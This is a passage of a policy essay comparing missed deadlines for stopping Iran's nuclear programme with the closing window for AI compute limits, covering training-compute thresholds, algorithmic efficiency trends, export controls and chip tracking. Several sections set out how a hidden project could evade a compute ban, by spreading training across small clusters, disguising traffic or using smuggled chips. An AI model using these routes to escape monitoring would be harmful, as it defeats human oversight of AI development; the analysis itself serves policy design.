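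Later reports sometimes dropped experts' caveats. In October 2013, The Jewish Press (2013) reported that Iran had "essentially" passed the point of no return and was only weeks from assembling a weapon. It cited Olli Heinonen, a former head of IAEA inspections, but he had said only that Iran had passed the point "in a certain way".

### The zone of immunity

Barak's deadline was about how long Israel could still act against Iran's programme. In November 2011 he told CNN that in "probably three quarters" of a year nobody would be able to do anything practical about it. The Forward's *Iran Only Year Away From Bomb* quotes him as saying that Iran was entering a "zone of immunity" by spreading its work over more sites and hiding parts of it. The most important protected site was Fordow, an enrichment plant deep inside a mountain near the city of Qom. The Washington Institute noted that no Israeli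 official had previously made clear that a lack of technical capacity might rule out a strike.

The deadline for stopping Iran depended on the means of intervention, as in Davis's example of the falling ball and the net. The United States had heavier bombs than Israel and the aircraft to carry them, so its deadline came later. It planned to act if Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, decided to build a bomb. Barak objected that Khamenei would put off the order until his sites were safe from an Israeli attack, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If so, Israel could no longer act alone by the time the United States saw the signal it was waiting for.

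Barak kept moving the date. In February 2012 he said Iran was "about to enter" the zone, and his memoir gives late 2012 as the expected start. By November 2012 he had postponed the critical point to "next spring or early summer", according to The Jewish Press (2012). He said this was because Iran had turned more than a third of its medium-enriched uranium into reactor fuel. The conversion changed how soon Iran could make a bomb, but it did not make Fordow easier to destroy.

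Barak later described three occasions between 2010 and 2012 when Israeli plans to attack Iran fell through, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel abuzz over reports that attacks on Iran were planned, abandoned* (2015). During one discussion, the military's chief of staff suggested that the armed forces were not ready, but Barak thought he was wrong.

When Israel attacked in June 2025, it relied on American bombers to strike Fordow with their heaviest bombs. Barak was right that Israel would struggle to destroy the site alone, but wrong that "no one" could do anything about it.

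### Breakout time

Breakout is a secret or sudden advance by a party that had agreed to hold back. Iran's breakout time is how long it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb after deciding to do so. It depends on how many centrifuges are running, how much enriched uranium is in stock, and how enriched it already is. It does not include the time needed to turn the uranium into a working weapon.

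In 2015 Iran and six world powers agreed to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Iran removed about two thirds of its centrifuges, reduced its stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms, and stopped enriching at Fordow. Middle East Eye reports that Iran also had to keep enrichment to 3.67% and admit inspectors, in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration estimated that the deal lengthened breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

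The purpose was to give other countries a longer response window, the time in which they could detect and respond to a breakout before it succeeded. Suppose inspectors would need a month to notice that Iran was breaking the agreement. A breakout time of one year would leave 11 months for negotiations, sanctions or a military operation, while a breakout time of two months would leave one month.

Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019. By mid-2021, Iran was estimated to need two months to reach weapons-grade uranium, according to The Jerusalem Post. In early 2023, a Pentagon official put the breakout time at about 12 days, too short for any response that was not already prepared. But American and Israeli officials believed that Iran had not decided to build a weapon, according to the United States Institute of Peace's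 *Israel*.

### The strikes of 2025 and 2026

On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, saying that Iran had reached "a point of no return" (Benson 2025, *‘We Had No Choice’*). Earlier that year the US director of national intelligence had said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

Other changes had made an attack easier. Israel had severely weakened Iran's Lebanese ally Hezbollah in late 2024, and Iran's Syrian ally Bashar al-Assad had lost power (Al-Monitor, *Iran's nuclear programme, Netanyahu's age-old obsession*, 2025). In 2012 Barak had expected Israel to lose its chance to attack as Iran's defences improved, but by 2025 its chance was better in some respects, because its enemies were weaker and the United States was willing to join in.

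The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could make a complete weapon in three to six months. Afterwards they estimated nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei, but the estimate had not changed by May.

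The bombing had probably not destroyed Iran's most valuable uranium. Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, enough for ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. Eric Brewer, who once led US intelligence assessments of the programme, thought this uranium was probably too deep underground for American bombs to reach. It may therefore be in a zone of immunity from both the American and Israeli air forces. In the spring of 2026, American officials considered sending troops into the tunnels at Isfahan to take it. This would remain possible for longer than bombing but would be much more dangerous.

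The strikes delayed Iran's programme but also made it harder to tell how close Iran was to a bomb. On 12 June 2025, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held any nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the bombed sites, so nobody outside Iran can reliably estimate its breakout time.

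Officials are still giving warnings. In September 2026, Al-Monitor's *Could Iran's nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* described alarm about another protected site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike. In December, The Jerusalem Post warned in a headline of a "shrinking strike window".

### Bad forecasts, successful delay or persuasion

The missed deadlines might show that the forecasters were wrong, that other countries slowed Iran down, or that politicians exaggerated the urgency to win support. Testing each explanation requires different evidence.

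If the forecasts were bad, we would expect Iran to have missed even the early steps towards a bomb before anyone had done much to stop it. This fits the 1990s fairly well. People expected a bomb by 1997, 1999 or 2000, but Iran did not announce that it could enrich uranium until 2006. Foreign pressure may explain some of the delay, since Russia cancelled a planned sale of centrifuges to Iran in 1995 after American objections.

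The best evidence that an action caused delay is a change in the estimate that follows the action and reverses when the action ends. The 2015 deal meets this test, because estimated breakout time rose when Iran accepted the deal's limits and fell after the United States withdrew and Iran stopped observing them. Inspectors measured the centrifuges and uranium for most of that period, so the estimates did not depend on politicians' impressions.

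The evidence for covert action is weaker. Dagan had expected Iran to master enrichment by the end of 2005. In January 2011 he said Iran would not have a bomb before 2015 because of measures taken against it. A computer worm had recently damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. Dagan opposed an early attack, so he had little reason to exaggerate the danger, but he was retiring as head of the agency responsible for much of the sabotage, which gave him a reason to praise its results.

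Comparing leaders' public statements with private ones can help show that they used deadlines as persuasion. In October 2012, a month after Netanyahu's speech at the United Nations, the Mossad told South African intelligence that Iran was not doing the work needed to produce weapons. This made the danger sound less immediate than Netanyahu had, but the two statements were compatible because he had spoken about the stock of uranium and the Mossad about building the weapon itself.

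A government can believe in a deadline and also use it to put pressure on others. *Restraining an Ally* (2018) reports that Israel repeatedly signalled in 2011 and 2012 that it might soon attack Iran alone, which alarmed American officials who feared a regional war. Barak's account of the abandoned plans suggests that he meant it. Trump's justification for the attack of February 2026 looks more like persuasion. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Strikes Iran Amid Nuclear Talks* reports that he presented no evidence for his claim that Iran had tried to rebuild its nuclear programme, and that satellite images of the sites mostly showed clean-up and work at places that earlier strikes had missed.

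Another possibility is that Iran chose not to build a bomb. US intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe it stopped developing a warhead in 2003, although Israel and some experts think it secretly continued parts of that work. Public warnings often did not distinguish between forecasts of how quickly Iran could build a weapon and forecasts that it would. The American estimate of nine months to a year after the June 2025 strikes applied only if Iran decided to build one, so the absence of a known Iranian bomb at the end of summer 2026 did not prove the estimate wrong.

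## Limits on the computing power used in training

Inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time because they could count its centrifuges and measure its uranium. A limit on AI training would depend on a similar count of chips. Anyone who knows how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run can calculate the most computation those chips could have done. A government can therefore ban training runs above a certain size without judging the models. But the ban becomes less effective over time, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation.

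### How a compute threshold works

Analysts measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). Some laws use a compute threshold only to decide which developers must report on safety, as California's SB 53 does at 10²⁶ FLOP. A ban needs more enforcement measures. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) proposes forbidding all training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requiring approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth of hardware in 2025) outside a monitored facility.

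An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a precision common in training. There are about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds in a year, so sixteen H100s working at half their maximum speed perform

$$16 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{23}$$

operations a year. They would need four years to reach the banned level, but only two weeks to pass 10²². The cluster limit thus gives good protection against a secret run above the upper threshold and almost none against one above the lower.

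Barnett gives two conditions for any such threshold to work. Dangerous models must require large, monitored clusters, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Splitting a run across many small sites undermines the first condition even if the total compute stays the same. Better algorithms undermine both. At first, they might let someone train a dangerous model below the threshold in a monitored data centre, where governments could still stop it by lowering the threshold. Later, they might let someone train one on a small cluster that nobody monitors. In Barnett's extreme case, someone can train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card, which would make control through computing power infeasible.

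### How fast the required compute is falling

Estimates of the yearly reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given capability range from 3-fold to 60-fold. Because these reductions compound, the required compute after three years would be 27 times lower at the slow rate and 216,000 times lower at the fast one.

Several estimates are near the low end, including three listed in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The research group Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall each year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about threefold from the prices of open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about fourfold in 2025. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues put the results of many tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*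 and estimated about sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now describes the fall as several-fold a year, possibly tenfold or more.

The top figure comes from *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, which looks at how much less computing power later models need in training to match the test scores of earlier ones. For some groups of models in the analysis, the computing power needed fell 16- to 26-fold a year. One reader found those numbers reasonable, if slightly high, as a measure of the computing power needed to reach a test score, but thought they overstated algorithmic progress. A developer who is catching up can train on a stronger model's answers or train specifically for the tests. Both reduce the computing power needed to reach a given score without making training more efficient in general. Still, a secret project under a ban would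 also be catching up and could use the same shortcuts, so the higher estimates deserve some weight.

Estimates also differ in whether they count gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ operations per model. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain was about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, which is below the usual range. Patel and Han doubt that the split would be the same for large models. Careful data filtering helps small models more because they have little capacity. Many improvements in method were meant to keep very large runs from breaking down, so they would do little for someone with sixteen chips.

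Efficiency gains can also change training time and the number of operations by different amounts. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* points out that developers can shorten training without reducing the number of operations, for example by keeping chips busier. In Marin, a project that builds AI models in public, operations fell more than time did. Its new design needed 6.7 times fewer operations in theory than its earlier one, but was only 3.6 times faster on the team's chips (Hall, 2026, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*). A legal threshold counts operations, so such a design would weaken it by the full factor of 6.7, while the owner of a small hidden cluster would finish training only 3.6 times faster.

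### Evidence from inside the laboratories

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models, which companies normally keep secret. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted a trend to 13 models. They found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

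Loss also falls when a developer uses more compute, so this doesn't mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong suggested that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the long-run average is a better guide than the recent slope. That average is roughly 0.05 a year from late 2022 to November 2026, about double the earlier rate. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a small amount of text.

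Anthropic answered on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Outsiders had usually guessed higher. The figure covers the later stages of training as well as pretraining, according to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, who called it very bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes estimates of training compute, replied that the strongest models could still have used more, since the disclosure covered only "most" models. Nesov guessed that one of the strongest, Claude Fable 5, used 3 ×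 10²⁶.

The disclosure gives more information about the level of compute than about the trend. Analysts who had put the frontier at several times 10²⁶ have to start their calculations from a lower number, which gives an earlier closing date whatever growth rate they assume.

### Working out a closing date

Suppose that a dangerous model is one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Sixteen H100s perform 2.5 × 10²³ a year, so training such a model on them within a year requires a 400-fold improvement. If the compute needed falls by a factor g every year, the time until a cluster that performs C operations a year can train a model that now takes M is

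$$t = \frac{\ln(M/C)}{\ln g}$$

The table gives the result in years, with two other starting points for comparison.

| Compute the model takes today | Falling 3-fold a year | Falling 6-fold a year | Falling 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 3.3 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| 10²⁶ | 5.4 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 10²⁷ | 7.5 | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Counting from December 2026, the middle row gives closing dates of spring 2032, spring 2030 and mid-2028. If a ban takes two years to negotiate and put into effect, work on it would have to start by spring 2030, spring 2028 or mid-2026, the last of which has already passed. A government that considers the three rates equally likely and wants to be 90% sure of acting in time would have to plan for the fastest one.

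An error in the rate shifts the date more than an error in the starting point. At the sixfold rate, a tenfold error in the estimate for the dangerous model moves the date by 1.3 years, while the choice between a 3-fold and a 60-fold rate moves it by four years.

The calculation leaves out faster chips. A limit in H100-equivalents allows for them if officials keep the conversion up to date. Under a limit of sixteen chips of any kind, the 3.3 years would shrink to 2.8 if chips doubled in speed every two years. Developers can also run an H100 about twice as fast by using less precise numbers, which would bring the date forward by about another five months. The owner of a hidden cluster could also run it for longer than a year, or improve a published model, which takes much less compute than training one from scratch.

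Other omitted factors would make the date later. A secret project would also need compute for experiments and failed runs. The estimates of g come from years in which rich companies tested new methods on very large clusters and some published what they found. A ban would remove much of that activity, but it might fall well short of stopping progress if AI systems take over more of the research.

Today's models may also be the wrong reference point. Barnett and his co-authors would let people keep using existing models because they consider them safe enough. On that view, the intervention stops working when a small cluster can train a more dangerous model, not when it can reproduce one of today's. Nobody knows how much compute that would take. The strongest models are not public either. Kaplan's charts include three that Anthropic has kept internal, and according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*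 (2026), the one from November scored well above the best model on sale. Governments would have to agree on a level of danger before any of these dates could be useful.

### Spreading a run over many sites

Even without better algorithms, someone could get around a limit on cluster size by distributing training across several permitted clusters. Four clusters of sixteen H100s each, costing about $2 million in total, could together perform 10²⁴ operations in a year, which is the threshold of the proposed ban. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in a year would take 400 clusters and about $200 million, which is a lot for a criminal group but little for a state or a large company.

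Training a model across several sites is difficult because the chips must exchange results constantly, and the internet is much slower than the cables inside a data centre. Distributed methods get around this by letting each site train its own copy of the model for a while before the sites merge their changes. In early 2026, a group that let participants join and leave over the ordinary internet finished Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, the training took about 5 × 10²³ operations, which is half the threshold of the proposed ban and roughly 1/200 of 10²⁶.

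Conventional runs by small organisations are further ahead. In August 2026 Marin began training a model with 535 billion weights on 792 Nvidia chips in eleven racks. It planned to use about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations over three months, according to 虎嗅网's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). By the arithmetic above, 43 permitted clusters could match that in the same time if communication between them took no time.

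The sites would run out of memory before they ran out of computing power. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes for each weight, and sixteen H100s hold 1.3 terabytes, enough for a model of about 80 billion weights. Marin's model would need more than 8 terabytes, so the sites would have to divide it among themselves, which requires far more communication than merging copies. Barnett therefore suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters. If that were not enough, he would consider lowering the permitted cluster size, leaving the search for distributed runs to intelligence agencies, or asking internet providers to look for the pattern of data that such runs produce, though a competent adversary might disguise the traffic.

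### Longer inference and new methods

A threshold on training compute does not limit inference, so developers can still make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer. Reasoning models do this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these models. OpenAI's loss data also support this explanation. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-5.2 barely improved on GPT-4 in pretraining, although it was released almost three years later and was far more capable. Nearly all the improvement came from later training and from reasoning.

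The threshold still captures some of this, because teaching a model to reason takes training compute. The length of task that models can complete has recently grown about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reasoning training takes up a sizeable share of developers' compute and can no longer expand so fast.

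The extra computation when a model is used also requires chips. Barnett points out that if a model becomes dangerous only when it works on a problem with thousands of chips, it may need a cluster that inspectors already monitor. But small clusters can do a great deal of inference. Marin's model uses 23 billion of its weights for each token, so it needs about 46 billion operations to produce one. Sixteen H100s could not train this model, but the finished model would fit on them at one byte per weight. They could in theory produce over 170,000 tokens a second. Even if slow memory cut that to a tenth, they could run hundreds of copies at once.

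New methods are harder to plan for because they may improve efficiency suddenly. In the formula, a one-off tenfold gain brings the closing date forward by 1.3 years at the sixfold rate. Barnett considers it speculative that an entirely new approach will need drastically less compute, but such an approach could make thresholds obsolete. Past efficiency trends would not predict it, so a planner has to include the risk as a separate chance of closing each year.

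### What the remedies would cost

Governments could lower the threshold as algorithms improve. At the sixfold rate, a threshold meant to cap ability at a fixed level would have to fall from 10²⁴ to 10²² in 2.6 years. This would burden people working far from the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, took 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so their ban would already cover models of that size. It would also cover the Marin run, an academic project meant to let outsiders study how training works. They defend the low figure by arguing that nobody knows where the danger begins and that setting the limit too high would be much worse than setting it too low.

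Shrinking the permitted cluster from sixteen H100s to four would delay the closing date by only nine months at the sixfold rate and four months at the sixty-fold rate. Inspectors would then have to track equipment worth about $125,000, which many universities and ordinary firms own. A cap on memory would be less intrusive, but it would keep people from running large models, even permitted ones, on their own machines.

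Slowing the research affects the date much more. If restrictions cut the yearly fall from sixfold to twofold, the closing date in the example would move from 3.3 years away to 8.6. Barnett thinks some restrictions would be needed for any restraint lasting more than a few months. He suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, which is more practical because few people can advance the frontier. This would fail if the researchers moved to countries that refused to cooperate, or if AI systems could do the research.

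Governments could not enforce such a rule by controlling chips. The largest models that Patel and Han trained took 10¹⁹ operations each, which sixteen H100s can perform in about 20 minutes. Results from small models do not always carry over to large ones, but a team with a legal cluster could test thousands of ideas a year. Governments would have to police what people study, which would affect universities and the freedom to publish.

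A treaty limiting capabilities research would also have to define it. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) tries to do this for limits on AI companies. Its definition would include some harmless work rather than miss some that matters, and it treats activities that use little compute as negligible. That is sensible for a company whose progress depends on huge experiments, but a treaty would have to account for low-compute activities as well.

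*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of its compute that a company spends on making AI more capable. Independent auditors would check how companies divide their chips between research and customers. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by about a year. Because a cap of this kind doesn't depend on the size of any single training run, it would still work after many of the changes that make a threshold on run size less effective. It would not constrain a project that hides its chips from the auditors.

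### Whether compute measures danger

Anthropic's disclosure revived the complaint that compute is a poor measure of what a model can do. McCandlish said compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect. According to IT之家, McCandlish also warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models, and said this threshold had already left an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face outside the rules. Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish wants regulators to consider what models can do and how much AI is speeding up research, as well as the size of individual training runs.

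Pretraining loss is one alternative. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies agree on levels of loss that none of them will pass until they can understand and monitor their models better. Loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as compute, so a limit based on it would not go out of date in the same way. But Kaplan objects that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code, and companies also measure it on different texts and in different units. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss, so a limit based on it could miss large improvements. Combined indexes of test results have a related problem, in that they did not jump in 2026 when OpenAI's loss did. METR researchers suspect this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers, as Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet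 mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports.

Tests of ability measure danger more directly than compute does, but developers can run them only once a model exists, and by then somebody may have copied it. Inspectors can limit compute before training starts, from outside the company and without seeing its methods. That is a good reason to base a ban on compute despite its faults as a measure, so long as the limit is far enough below the dangerous level. The proposed limit of 10²⁴ is one hundredth of 10²⁶. At the sixfold rate, better algorithms would use up that margin in 2.6 years.

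## Export controls on chips and tracking where chips are

Governments can enforce a limit on training only while they can find the chips. The United States is also trying to keep the best chips out of China. Denying chips to a rival stops working when the rival can make or obtain enough of them, while tracking stops working when too many chips are missing from records, whoever has them. When an American company sells chips to a Chinese one under licence, denial has failed, but officials still know who bought them. Chips that disappear from a distributor's warehouse in a friendly country may never reach China, but officials can no longer account for them.

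### Controls, gaps and licences

The first Trump administration stopped the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. It also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. The Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, as Kyle Chan (2026) of the Brookings Institution told Congress. The Netherlands and Japan also agreed to restrict chipmaking tools, according to the American Action Forum.

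Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, responded with versions the rules did not cover. Chinese companies could buy one, the H800, for almost seven months before officials banned it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that wants stronger controls. Another, the H20, was slow at training but 20% faster than the banned H100 at inference. About a million H20s were in China by early 2025, when the US government temporarily halted further shipments.

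Advance notice also weakened the controls. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The American plan to restrict HBM leaked almost six months before the rule came out in December 2024. By then Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million stacks, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's share to last until 2026. The delay of almost six months therefore helped supply Huawei for about two years. Delay is unusually harmful to export controls because buyers can use the time to stockpile.

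Policy has since loosened. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Commerce Department approved sales of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the head of the department's export control bureau had pressed staff to approve Nvidia's H200 faster. If all the approved chips were H200s, which calculate about as fast as H100s, they would roughly equal Huawei's output for 2026.

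In July, deliveries of licensed H200 chips to China were negligible, and both Washington and Beijing were scrutinising the trade, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter before it stopped shipping them.

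Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that serve Chinese firms. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days, which means mid-February 2027.

Policymakers in Washington are still divided over chip export restrictions. Days after that announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions (ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026)). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed several bills that would impose them (Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026)).

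### How far China is from supplying itself

Denial is possible because very few companies can make the necessary parts. TSMC manufactures Nvidia's processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron supply its HBM. Only ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Barnett notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have historically taken decades to mature.

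American export regulations include a test for whether a control can still work. "Foreign availability" exists when a supplier outside the United States offers a product of comparable quality in large enough quantities to make the control ineffective.

Huawei is far from meeting that condition. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, does about half as much arithmetic per second as Nvidia's H100, which came out in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will be equivalent to 23 million. Huawei's output would therefore be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the most favourable end of the estimate. Testimony published by the Hudson Institute in June cites a lower figure, 1% to 2% of American output.

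Much of Huawei's production still depends on foreign memory. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled, 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese firms supplied, it would still make only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

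Chinese factories also lack EUV machines, so they print advanced chips with older ones, which takes more steps and ruins more chips. Within one or two years, they aim to raise yearly production of advanced wafers, the silicon discs they cut into chips, from 20,000 to 100,000. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype EUV machine, but Chan thinks commercial use is probably years away. In an optimistic case for 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100 chips. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. All these forecasts assume the controls on tools and memory remain in force.

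Satellite pictures give an independent check. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the electrical capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, from the cooling equipment on and around its buildings. They then worked out how many of the chips Huawei had sold would fill the site. Their estimate was 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a likely range of 36,000 to 141,000. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much computing capacity.

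Whether 7% is enough depends on what the United States wants to prevent. If Horinger's chips worked together at half their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in

$$\frac{10^{26}}{81{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.5} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds}$$

or about a month. As Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026, most of the Claude models that the company released that year took less computation than that. If the aim of denial is to stop China from training any model of this size, the point of no return has probably passed, at least as far as hardware is concerned. If the aim is to keep China's total computing capacity far below America's, so that its companies can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users, Epoch AI's forecasts suggest that denial can work until at least 2030.

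Huawei's software makes the chips harder to use than these figures suggest. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Ascend 950 chips were already handling substantial live traffic for one of its models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Another Chinese company, Meituan, says it has trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* discusses whether that is technically plausible.

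### Whether controls delay China's independence or hasten it

Chan thinks the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up Chinese chipmaking over a longer period. Because of the controls, the government made self-sufficiency a priority, and Chinese AI companies worked with Huawei and its competitors to make domestic chips usable. Nvidia had at least 90% of the Chinese market before 2023, but by 2025 Chinese designers had 41%.

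The Council on Foreign Relations argues the opposite, calculating that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI companies, also wants tighter controls and warns that the opportunity to secure an American lead may not last long.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating all the controls as one policy. China would probably want its own chip industry under any of them, but the controls on tools and memory directly limit what that industry can make. Controls on finished chips affect it mainly by giving it customers, and Huawei already has more than it can supply. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, September 2026) reports that the company shelved plans to sell AI chips abroad because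 it could not meet Chinese demand. Selling more Nvidia chips to China would therefore do little at present to reduce Huawei's production.

Chan's argument about software is stronger. Companies with plenty of Nvidia chips would have less reason to spend months fixing Huawei's software, and Epoch AI agrees that such fixes could eventually make Ascend chips much more competitive. But relaxing the controls might not restore China's dependence on Nvidia, since Beijing has scrutinised purchases even when Washington allowed them.

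The dispute also depends on when an American lead would matter most. Suppose strict controls bring China's independence forward from 2036 to 2032, but leave it with much less computing power until then. A government that expects the most dangerous period in AI development before 2030 would accept that exchange, while one that expects it in 2035 might not. (Secrecy about centrifuges in the 1960s could likewise only buy time.)

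### Why the number of missing chips matters more than the share

Smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to an estimate cited in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and any of them can divert it. Prosecutors and journalists have uncovered more than ten smuggling schemes, which set a minimum for the total. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher Tavenner interviewed, said nobody knows whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling remains hidden. The true total could therefore be twice what investigators have found, or ten times as much.

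Legal chips are spreading too. In September 2026, *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) put the capacity of data centres of all kinds at 56 gigawatts in the United States, over 24 in China and about 31 in the rest of the world. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a small country whose share stays the same will have about 11 times as much AI computing capacity in two years, and its government may refuse to take part in tracking.

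Barnett points out that officials could know where most of the world's chips are and still lose control, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips, however many exist worldwide. An H100 running at half speed performs about 4 × 10²¹ operations in three months, so a secret run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 25,000 H100s for that long. The smuggled chips alone could support 18 such runs at once if each were about as fast as an H100 and somebody could bring them together. The table shows how tracking enough of the chips gets harder as the world's stock grows.

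| World stock, in H100-equivalents | Missing if officials track 99% | Share they must track to keep fewer than 25,000 missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 97.5% |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 99.75% |
| 100 million | 1 million | 99.975% |

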